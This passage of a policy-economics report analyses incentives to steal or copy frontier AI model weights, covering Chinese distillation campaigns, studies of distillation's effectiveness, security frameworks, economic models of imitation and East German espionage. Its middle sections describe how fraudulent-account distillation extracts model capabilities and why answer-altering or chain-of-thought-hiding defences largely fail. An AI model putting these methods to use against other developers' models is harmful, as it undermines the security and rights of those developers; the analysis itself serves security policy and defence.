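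*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond, and many who think about leaving will stay. But publication records suggest that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, with about two-thirds of those who left going to China. The pandemic and better opportunities in China probably account for part of the rise.

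Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) found that investigating scientists' foreign ties also affected research. They compared the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists before and after the National Institutes of Health began such investigations in 2018. Scientists who had worked with researchers in China became less productive than those who had worked with researchers in other countries.

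These studies cover university scientists, but AI companies depend on the same pool of talent. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Suspicion of bias may also make enforcement harder to defend. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

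Deterring the illustrative firm would save the developer an expected $160 million (a 20% chance of losing $800 million). If the investigations drove away enough researchers to delay its next model by a month, the developer would lose the $200 million assumed earlier for such a delay and be worse off overall. A researcher who moves to a rival in China can also take years of experience along without stealing anything. Narrow cases built on evidence of copying, like the theft charges against Ding, should frighten fewer researchers than a programme that treats ties to China as grounds for suspicion.

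## How cheaper ways of copying a model affect the incentive to steal weights

So far, the state in the example has had two options: steal the released model's weights, or wait six months for an equal model of its own. A real follower has cheaper ways to catch up. It can distil the leader's model, steal the research ideas behind it or hire people who know them, or download an open-weight model. The value of the weights (V) is only what stealing them would add to the best of these alternatives.

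| Way of catching up | What the follower gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The model itself, even before release | Knowledge of how to build the next one |
| Distillation | An imitation of selected skills | Skills that imitation transfers badly, and anything unreleased |
| Research ideas, stolen or hired | Methods that work for several generations of models | A finished model, and the chips to train one |
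| Open-weight models | A finished model, free and usually legal | The leader's newest abilities |

Suppose distillation would give the illustrative state an equal model after three months instead of six. The state gains $200 million for each month it has such a model, so distillation is worth $600 million to it, and stolen weights would add only $400 million. With strong security, and leaving penalties aside, its expected gain from theft is

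0.2 × $400 million − $150 million = −$70 million.

The state does not try to steal the weights but still gets the $600 million from distillation. If the developer blocks distillation and changes nothing else, the weights are worth $1,000 million again, and the state expects to gain $50 million by trying to steal them. Strong security deters this state only if distillation is worth more than $250 million to it. Under ordinary security, the state would try to steal the weights even with distillation available, because it would expect to gain $190 million.

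In this example, six months is how far behind the state would be without distillation. Published lags already include any gains Chinese developers have made from distillation, so deducting those gains from an estimate of V based on published lags would count them twice.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a follower sends it many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. The most useful answers include the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. American developers usually show users only a summary of it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a follower can also use the stronger model to clean training data or grade its own model's work.

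Grading matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI notes that generating the attempts takes most of the computing power, and that the attempts must come from the model being trained. A follower therefore has to do most of this work itself. Distillation saves it some computing power, but it still needs chips.

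### The distillation campaigns and China's reply

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

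Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses and account data, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Most of this evidence is in private logs, so outsiders cannot check it. Lambert estimates that the exchanges produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks that is enough to improve a model meaningfully, but expects DeepSeek's small share to have had a negligible effect on its next model.

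The US government made broader accusations on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also alleged that distillation was the core of the six companies' AI development.

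Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later updates. The agencies also repeat the White House's claim that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert judges from the timing, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. These problems make the advisory a weak guide to how much particular models gained from distillation, though they do not show that the companies did not distil American models.

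China replied the next day. According to the translation in its *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China had developed its AI through self-reliance.

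The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply is less convincing on the fraudulent accounts. It called the geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair, which doesn't show that the companies followed them. American companies can use Chinese open-weight models without evading any such restriction.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters found independent evidence of the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Official Chinese documents encourage distillation in industry but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' claim that the government knows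 about the practice, but is far from showing that the government directs it. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that researchers with ties to the armed forces and defence industry have published work on distilling models without being detected.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Directly measuring the effect of distilled data would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without it. CNAS notes that outside analysts lack the data and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence comes from smaller experiments and people who train models.

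Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. The largest scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 62.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for R1. The smallest scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation might let a follower use several times less computing power to match a model, but probably not ten times less. The Qwen models had the advantage of learning from R1's full reasoning, which DeepSeek does not hide.

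Distillation can work much better on one kind of problem than on another. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on reasoning from three commercial American models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to 52% to 55%, while training on questions and answers alone brought it to 3%. On harder mathematics, training on the reasoning brought it to 12% to 16%, hardly better than the 11% from questions and answers alone.

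Reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that small models did best when trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning. They also had a weak model expand summaries of a stronger model's reasoning into full chains of thought. After reinforcement learning, small models trained on these reconstructions did about as well as those trained on the original reasoning. Hiding the chain of thought may therefore protect a model less than developers hope, although the experiments used models far smaller than those the Chinese companies train.

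People who train models disagree about how much a follower would lose without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation mainly provides a cheap start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Chinese developers could instead pay domestic experts to write examples, and DeepSeek has already trained a version of R1 without any initial examples of reasoning. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils other models, so he knows the method well but has an interest in defending it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing distillation would be only a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with their own data.

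A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest in distillation campaigns unless they paid off. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth more than it costs, but an inexpensive campaign can pay off without doing much to narrow the gap.

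*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a model trained to copy another's behaviour does much worse as a task gets longer. A small mistake can put the copy in a situation that the original's examples did not cover, where it makes further mistakes. The copy's benchmark scores may approach the original's even if it has not learned to recover from errors.

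Some tests of Chinese models fit this explanation. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind leading American models at breaking into software, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. A shortage of chips or different priorities could have the same effect. The White House has claimed that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this no longer consistently holds, and gives the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

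If long hacking operations are hard for a model to learn by imitation, an intelligence service can replace stolen weights with distillation less easily than a firm that sells a chatbot can. Suppose a distilled model is worth only $200 million to the illustrative state. Stolen weights then add $800 million, and the state expects to gain $10 million by attacking strong security. The same distillation campaign could therefore remove a firm's reason to steal weights without removing the state's.

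### Research ideas and the people who have them

A follower can also try to steal the methods that produced the model. RAND has extended its security scale to cover them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a follower whose methods are eight months out of date needs twice as much computing power to match the leader. New methods are therefore especially valuable to a country that is short of chips.

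The framework has five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. It lists 44 ways to obtain ideas and draws on the judgements of 20 experts. Its measures add to those that protect weights. A developer may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas.

| Insight security level | Main measures |
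|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and industry best practice |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, insider-threat programmes, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

From level 2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation. The developer divides information, staff and computer systems so that ideas exist in fewer places and fewer people know a complete method.

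A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and many employees need them to do their jobs. With a data limit that would make copying the weights take 231 days, a 50-kilobyte description of a training method could be copied in half a second. The experts warned that someone could give away even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a casual conversation at a party. They also judged that spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker.

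Outsiders can sometimes work out an idea without stealing anything. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI notes that academics nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Security measures cannot hide the fact that a product works, and rivals who know something is possible have a reason to attempt it.

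Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some ideas are worth more strategically than any single model, because a follower can use them in every later model it trains. But the follower needs enough chips, data, engineers and time to apply them. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's methods immediately might need three months for a new training run. Suppose stolen ideas would give the illustrative state an equal model after four months instead of six, and that it cannot distil. This has the same effect as shortening the lead to four months. The released weights are worth $600 million, and strong security deters the state.

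Stealing weights can also be more attractive if the intruder may find valuable ideas on the same network. When the state can use distillation, the weights are worth an additional $400 million to it. If a successful break-in also brought ideas worth more than $350 million, the total would exceed the state's $750 million threshold for attempting the theft.

Hiring is a legal way to obtain much of the same knowledge. Suppose the state's leading developer recruits 20 researchers from its American rival at $2 million a year each. That would cost $40 million a year, less than the value of one week's lead in the example, about $46 million. In practice, leading labs can usually outbid those behind them. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers also move towards the leading labs.

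If followers learned enough from the leader, they would need fewer experiments and could put more of their computing power into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.AI did not. This evidence is too limited to show that hiring and borrowed ideas save followers much experimentation.

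### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models put an upper limit on V, the value of the weights to the state, even if the leader closes its own channels. If another developer published an equal model four months after the leader's release, blocking distillation would raise V from $400 million to $600 million instead of $1,000 million, and strong security would still deter the state. The state would attempt the theft only if its next-best source were worth less than $250 million.

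This fallback may itself depend on distillation. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and they might release them later if they could no longer distil from American models. The effect could be gradual, because developers can also learn from one another's models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that company's model. Lambert suspects that open-weight models may even be easier to learn from than the strongest closed ones.

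### Why the channels need a joint budget

The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A developer can also move these users to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* explains. But accounts are cheap to replace, and cloud companies that resell the models may have promised their customers not to share prompts with the developer.

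In tests, altering a model's answers has usually done little to hinder distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) measured nine defences on three benchmarks, and the only substantial effect among the 27 results came from removing the chain of thought, which cut the benefit of distillation to 46% of its usual level on a mathematics test. In every other case at least 93% of the benefit remained, even though the attacker did nothing to get around the defences. Javaheri and colleagues also found that student models trained on deliberately degraded answers caught up after reinforcement learning, unless the degradation was so severe that the teacher became almost useless.

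A developer can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, but this makes the model more attractive to steal. In the illustrative case, weights stolen five months before release were worth $2,000 million to the state. If the state can distil the model once it is released, the early theft gains it seven months of use instead of ten and is worth $1,400 million. State-resistant security, which gives the theft a 10% chance of success, narrowly deters it, because the state would expect to lose $10 million by trying. If the developer also prevents distillation after release, the state would expect to gain $50 million from the same attempt.

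A developer that ignores distillation when setting its weight-security budget can easily misjudge both the budget and distillation. Suppose distillation costs the illustrative developer $100 million and society as a whole $2 billion, while theft of the released model's weights costs them $800 million and $5 billion.

| Illustrative figures, $ million | Chance of weight theft | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
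|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security, distillation open | 0% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Strong security, distillation blocked | 20% | 160 | 1,000 |
| State-resistant security, distillation open | 0% | 100 | 2,000 |
| State-resistant security, distillation blocked | 0% | 0 | 0 |

While distillation is still possible, the $400 million upgrade from strong to state-resistant security has no benefit, because strong security already deters the theft. Once the developer blocks distillation, the same upgrade saves society $1,000 million. A government that assessed the two measures separately could reject the upgrade as useless and then approve blocking distillation, which makes the upgrade necessary.

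Blocking distillation under strong security halves society's expected loss but raises the developer's by $60 million, before counting the cost of the block. A developer might therefore reasonably tolerate some distillation, even if its government wanted it blocked.

A partial block might suit both society and the developer. If it halved the value of distillation to the state, from $600 million to $300 million, the state would still expect to lose $10 million by trying to steal the weights. If the harm from distillation also fell by half, society's expected loss would be $1,000 million, the same as with a complete block, and the developer's would be $50 million. But if the block worked slightly better than planned and cut the value of distillation to less than $250 million, the state would try to steal the weights after all.

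## What economic models of imitation predict for leaders and followers

The calculations so far began with a model that a developer had already trained. The risk of copying also affects whether developers train a model at all. A leader that expects rivals to copy its work may decide the work isn't worth doing, and a follower that expects to copy may decide to wait. Economists have studied both decisions since the early 1980s, mostly with patents and ordinary industrial products in mind.

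### The stand-alone and preemption incentives

*R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) analyses two firms that could each develop the same innovation. Development gets cheaper over time, so the firms decide when to develop it as well as whether to. After one succeeds, the other may also benefit by imitating the innovation or buying a licence.

Each firm has two reasons to innovate:

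stand-alone incentive = profit if it innovates − profit if nobody does

preemption incentive = profit if it innovates first − profit if its rival does

A firm without rivals would consider only the stand-alone incentive, which is the profit the innovation would add. Each month of delay costs the firm a month of that profit, but it saves a month's interest on the development cost, and the cost itself falls. The firm innovates once the lost profit outweighs these savings. A firm with a rival also has to consider the follower payoff, which is what it would earn if the rival moved first. The preemption incentive is how much more it would earn by moving first itself.

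Without imitation, a rival's success normally leaves a firm worse off than it is today. The firm's incentive to preempt its rival is then larger than its incentive to innovate without a rival, so the firms race, and each may innovate earlier than it would like. Imitation raises the payoff to the follower, the firm that doesn't innovate first. If that payoff exceeds today's profit, a firm gains whichever firm innovates, so it has less reason to hurry. If copying is also much cheaper than developing, each firm may wait for the other to pay for development.

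Katz and Shapiro conclude that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. In an invented example, the leader now earns 6 a month and the follower 2. A minor improvement by either firm would raise both firms' profits by 10%, so the leader would gain more from it. If a major innovation were impossible to copy, the leader would earn 10 by developing it, or the follower would earn 9, and the other firm would earn nothing. The leader would therefore have slightly more at stake. If the major innovation were easy to copy, each firm would earn 4, so the leader would lose 2 and the follower would gain 2.

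| Invented monthly figures | Leader's stand-alone incentive | Leader's preemption incentive | Follower's stand-alone incentive | Follower's preemption incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, easy to copy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Major, impossible to copy | 4 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Major, easy to copy | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The minor improvement is worth three times as much to the leader as to the follower because the leader has more sales to apply it to. The leader pays for it once it is cheap enough, and the follower copies it. If nobody can copy the major innovation, being first is worth slightly more to the leader than to the follower, so the leader develops it first. If the major innovation is easy to copy, it eliminates the leader's advantage and cuts its profit from 6 to 4. The leader will not develop it, and the follower will do so only if a gain of 2 a month justifies the cost.

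A frontier model that makes earlier models hard to sell is a major innovation in this sense, so weak security should discourage the leading developer more than its followers. Yet leading American developers have kept training more capable models while followers distilled those models. Either copying is still too difficult to eliminate their advantage, or a lead of several months earns enough to pay for the training.

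A leader could also remove the need for theft by selling the follower a licence. But Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, find that firms will not license major innovations, although equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, model inventions with weak legal protection and find that nobody imitates small inventions, while inventors protect large ones mainly through secrecy. Developers that keep their best weights to themselves behave as both models predict.

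### A race in which the result may leak

Most innovations are neither impossible to copy nor certain to be copied. Suppose two equal developers race to build a model. The winner gets 10 and the loser 0 if the winner keeps the result to itself. If it leaks, each gets 4. The total falls from 10 to 8 because the two then compete for the same customers. With a probability λ of a leak, the expected payoffs are

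winner: 10(1 − λ) + 4λ = 10 − 6λ

loser: 4λ

difference: (10 − 6λ) − 4λ = 10(1 − λ).

| Chance of a leak (λ) | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the developers would earn nothing without the new model, the winner's stand-alone incentive equals its payoff. Its preemption incentive is the gain from being first, which is the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs. Security that cuts the chance of a leak from 60% to 20% raises the winner's payoff by 38%, from 6.4 to 8.8, but doubles the gain from being first, from 4 to 8, because it also lowers the loser's payoff by 1.6.

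The doubling depends on a leak making the two developers equal, but a thief short of chips would not fully catch up. If a leak left the winner with 5 and the loser with 3, the gain from being first would be 10 − 8λ, and the same security would raise that gain from 5.2 to 8.4.

Better security matters more to a developer that already has a profitable lead. If it earns 6 without the new model, its stand-alone incentive is 4 − 6λ, where λ is the chance of a leak. Cutting that chance from 60% to 20% raises the incentive from 0.4 to 2.8. If the chance is above two-thirds, the developer would prefer that nobody built the model.

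Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, shows how such incentives translate into research effort. In her model, identical firms choose how fast to do research at every moment, and faster research costs more but is more likely to succeed soon. The first to succeed receives the innovator's reward. The others copy it immediately at no cost and receive a smaller imitator's reward. Reinganum proves that a larger reward for imitation makes every firm do research more slowly. When two firms face no deadline, her solution for their speed at the start of the race simplifies to

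speed = 2/3 × k × (innovator's reward − imitator's reward)

where k is the productivity of research. Speed is therefore proportional to the gain from being first. If we use the payoffs of the leak game as the rewards, cutting the chance of a leak from 60% to 20% doubles the speed of both firms. It doesn't make them richer. Each firm's expected profit after research costs is one-third of the innovator's reward plus two-thirds of the imitator's, which falls from 3.73 to 3.47. The firms spend slightly more on the faster race than they gain from the better protection.

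If the innovator and the imitator receive the same reward, firms with no deadline do no research, because each waits for another to succeed. With a deadline, they do some research, because all the others might fail. The effect of adding more firms depends on how they share the market. If rewards are fixed, adding firms makes each one speed up, and the factor of 2/3 in the formula becomes 4/5 with three firms. But more imitators may reduce what each firm earns. In an example where innovators and imitators earn the same, Reinganum finds that more rivals make each firm slow down.

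### When it pays to wait and copy

In Reinganum's model, firms copy for free. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel's *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (2019) varies the cost of imitation and lets two firms decide when to enter a growing, uncertain market. If imitation is cheap, the second firm enters immediately after the first, so both try to go second. If it is expensive, the second firm waits longer, which gives the first a temporary monopoly, so both race to be first. At a critical cost between the two, the firms neither race nor hold back, and their combined value is highest.

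Leaving out interest and uncertainty, a firm does better by going first if

monthly profit as the only seller × months of lead > cost of developing − cost of copying.

Training the illustrative developer's model cost $1,000 million. Suppose the model earns $200 million a month while it has no equal competitor. If copying would cost $400 million, going first is more profitable than copying when the lead lasts more than three months. If copying would cost $100 million, the lead has to last more than four and a half months. Published lags range from four to seven months, so at the lower copying cost the developer could not be sure that going first was the better choice.

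Billette de Villemeur and colleagues also find that waiting becomes more likely when demand grows quickly and is hard to predict. The AI market has both features, but its leading firms seem to race anyway. They may expect copying to stay difficult, or they may value being first for reasons other than profit.

*Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the model, compares medicines with vaccines. Other firms can copy most medicines easily, so drug companies depend on patents. Vaccines are much harder to copy because the finished product does not reveal the details of its production. Model weights resemble both, since a thief can use a stolen model as it is but cannot learn from the weights how to train the next one. The 2014 version also predicts that innovators rely more on secrecy and patents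 when imitation is cheap. This is consistent with developers spending more on security as their models become easier to steal, provided the security works.

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared the cost of imitation and innovation for 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and within four years rivals had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products.

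Copying the illustrative model at 65% of its original cost would save $350 million, and a lead of less than two months would be enough to make going first worthwhile. Stealing the weights can be far cheaper. If each attempt costs C and independently succeeds with probability p, a state that can keep trying will spend an average of C / p per successful theft.

| Illustrative case | Cost per successful theft, $ million | Share of training cost | Lead that makes going first worthwhile |
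|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | 83 | 8% | 4.6 months |
| Strong security | 750 | 75% | 1.3 months |
| State-resistant security | 1,500 | 150% | Any lead |

The last column applies to a firm that could either train its own model or receive, at cost, one that its government has stolen. Ordinary security leaves copying much cheaper than it was for the average product in the 1981 study, while strong security raises the cost to a similar level. Developers therefore have a further reason to buy strong security, since it reduces the advantage of waiting for a stolen model even if it does not deter the state.

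### Theft in the middle of a race

Theft can have the opposite effect on effort if the race is still going on. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a race in which a firm must complete two stages in order to win the prize. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up. Stealing the result of the first stage would let the follower catch up, so it could make both firms work harder.

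A frontier model can be both a product and a step towards the next model. Theft reduces what the developer earns from the product, which discourages investment, but it can also let the follower catch up with the developer in the race to build the next model. The stolen model may also help the follower's researchers. Katz and Ordover (1990) point out that knowledge from other firms can encourage research if it makes a firm's own work more productive. The effect on total investment depends on how much of a model's value comes from sales and how much from its use in further research.

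The leader can also be the one that copies. In Cabral and Polak (2012), *Standing on the Shoulders of Babies*, a dominant firm and a small rival both do research, and a firm that fails can make an imperfect copy of the other's success. Customers pay a premium, b, for the dominant firm's product, and a copy is worth l less than the original. Their profit formulas give these chances of success:

dominant firm: r₀ = l − (l − b) × r₁

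small firm: r₁ = (l − b) × (1 − r₀)

When copies are poor (l = 0.8), raising the dominant firm's premium from zero to 0.4 increases the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 69% to 78%. When copies are good (l = 0.3), raising the premium from zero to 0.2 reduces that chance from 41% to 34%, because the small firm nearly gives up and its chance of success falls from 23% to 7%. If only the largest AI developers could afford good security, smaller ones might face the same problem.

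Cabral and Polak's model also implies that stronger barriers to imitation increase innovation, but they put little weight on that result. They note Cadot and Lippman's earlier finding that incentives to innovate do not always rise with the barriers. A leader that is safe from imitation may feel less pressure to improve its product.

### Models of economic espionage

In most economic models of imitation, any competitor can attempt it. A smaller group deals with deliberate spying. Whitney and Gaisford, in *Economic Espionage as Strategic Trade Policy* (1996), treat spying as a way for a government to help its own firm against a foreign competitor.

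In a simple example of such a setting, two firms from different countries sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output. Each has a unit cost of 40 and knows a different production secret that would reduce the other's unit cost by 6. The table shows the profit of one country's firm, before deducting what its government spends on spying.

| Invented figures | Other country does not spy | Other country spies |
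|---|---|---|
| Own country does not spy | 400 | 324 |
| Own country spies | 576 | 484 |

If spying costs each government 50, both will spy, and each country ends up with 434 instead of the 400 it would have if neither did. Each firm learns something the other knew, and the price falls from 60 to 56, so customers gain too. If spying costs 100, both governments still spy, because each is better off doing so whatever the other does. But each country ends up with 384 and would have preferred an agreement not to spy.

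For frontier weights, espionage is more likely to consist mainly of the follower stealing from the leader. In the example, the thief's firm then earns 576, and the victim's profit falls from 400 to 324. The example also assumes that the secrets already exist, so it leaves out any effect of spying on the decision to create them.

*Inventing or Spying?* (Cozzi, 2001) models an economy in which people can either invent or try to steal other people's ideas. Suppose spies capture 30% of the value of new ideas, and people move between the two activities until both pay equally well. Then 30% of them will be spies. If each inventor's output stays the same, the economy produces 30% fewer ideas than it would if everyone invented. A state with a limited number of good engineers faces a similar loss if it assigns many of them to analysing stolen technology.

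Grabiszewski and Minor's *Economic Espionage* (2019) models a firm that invests in research and a foreign competitor that may steal the results. In a game like this, the firm can avoid theft by producing something less valuable. With strong security, the illustrative state tries to steal the weights only if they are worth more than $750 million to it. Suppose the developer could train either the usual model, worth $1,000 million to the state, or a smaller one, worth $700 million. The usual model exposes the developer to an expected loss of $160 million from theft, so the developer trains the smaller one unless the usual model would earn at least $160 million more. Deterring the theft by any means would lead the developer to train the usual model instead.

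### How much East Germany gained from espionage

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate how much stolen technology helped East German industry, using the Stasi security ministry's unusually complete database of what its spies stole. They find that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

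They describe the data and method in a working paper, also titled *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017). The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants delivered between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source and keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match about 150,000 items to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the amount of information each sector received over three years with what happened to productivity over the next three. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the output that a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated

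change in the productivity gap = ρ × (items received / sector output) + other factors

where the gap is West German productivity relative to East German. The other factors include patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, and lasting differences between sectors and years. They found that ρ was −0.049. A sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, which is one standard deviation, narrowed its gap by about 7 percentage points.

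A simple comparison of sectors could understate the benefit of espionage. The Stasi may have sent more spies to industries where it expected East Germany to fall behind, and there would also have been more to steal from Western firms that innovated quickly. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of information unrelated to a sector's prospects.

Glitz and Meyersson first predicted each sector's information from the informants who were already active in 1970, since the Stasi had placed them before later developments were known. This gave a ρ of −0.066. They then used the loss of productive informants, many of whom probably stopped because they retired, changed jobs or feared exposure, and got −0.121. The second method could exaggerate the effect if West Germany caught more spies in the industries where it was advancing fastest, but they found no sign that it did. Chance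 could explain the difference between each estimate and −0.049. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information, and found no comparable narrowing of their gaps with West Germany.

Versions and summaries of the study give different totals for the effect of espionage. The 2017 working paper estimates that West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany, which was 189% in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. A version published by the Barcelona School of Economics says 9.5% larger. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, citing another 2017 version, reports that East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower. Some of these figures describe the gap and others the ratio, but this does not explain all the differences. Adding 6.3 points to a gap of 189% lowers the East-to-West ratio by only about 2%, so the estimate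 must have changed between versions. The starting point also changed, since ITIF reports that West German productivity was 3.6 times East German, while a gap of 189% means 2.9 times.

The estimated effect of one standard deviation of additional information changed much less, from 6.6 points in Glitz and Meyersson's December 2016 draft to 6.9 in June 2017 and 7.3 according to ITIF (2022). The finding that stolen information raised productivity is therefore more reliable than any single estimate of the total.

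Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains. This matters for model weights because a single file can contain most of what a thief wants. ITIF reports that the programme returned more than 500 times its cost, but that average is a poor guide to any particular operation because most informants delivered little. Half of them supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

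The gains were also larger in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. Those sectors probably had more of the engineers and equipment needed to use what the spies brought back. If the same is true of AI, a country with capable developers and a large stock of chips would gain more from stolen weights than one without them. But such a country could also catch up sooner on its own, which limits the value of the theft.

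Industrial secrets took time to obtain and use. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered relevant material in May, June and September 1988, at least 18 months later. That delay is longer than the six-month lead in the illustrative case. However, a thief that obtained model weights quickly could use them much sooner than East German factories used stolen industrial secrets.

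Espionage also tended to replace East Germany's own research, which Glitz and Meyersson measured by patent applications. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure, partly for this reason. She argues that secrecy conflicted with the openness science needs, and that the country's own innovation suffered as it spent more on stealing technology. Glitz and Meyersson accept that domestic research suffered, but regard the programme as a success overall because productivity still rose. A state that relied on stolen weights could similarly save on training runs now, but its developers would get less practice and might struggle if better security later stopped the thefts.

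East Germany had stronger reasons to steal technology than most countries because a Western embargo kept it from buying advanced technology, and it relied more on espionage as the embargo tightened. American chip controls could have a similar effect on China. But East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers, and Glitz and Meyersson found that the espionage did not affect West German productivity growth. So although their study shows what a thief can gain, it doesn't measure the victim's losses when the thief becomes a competitor.

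### What theft does to the victim's research

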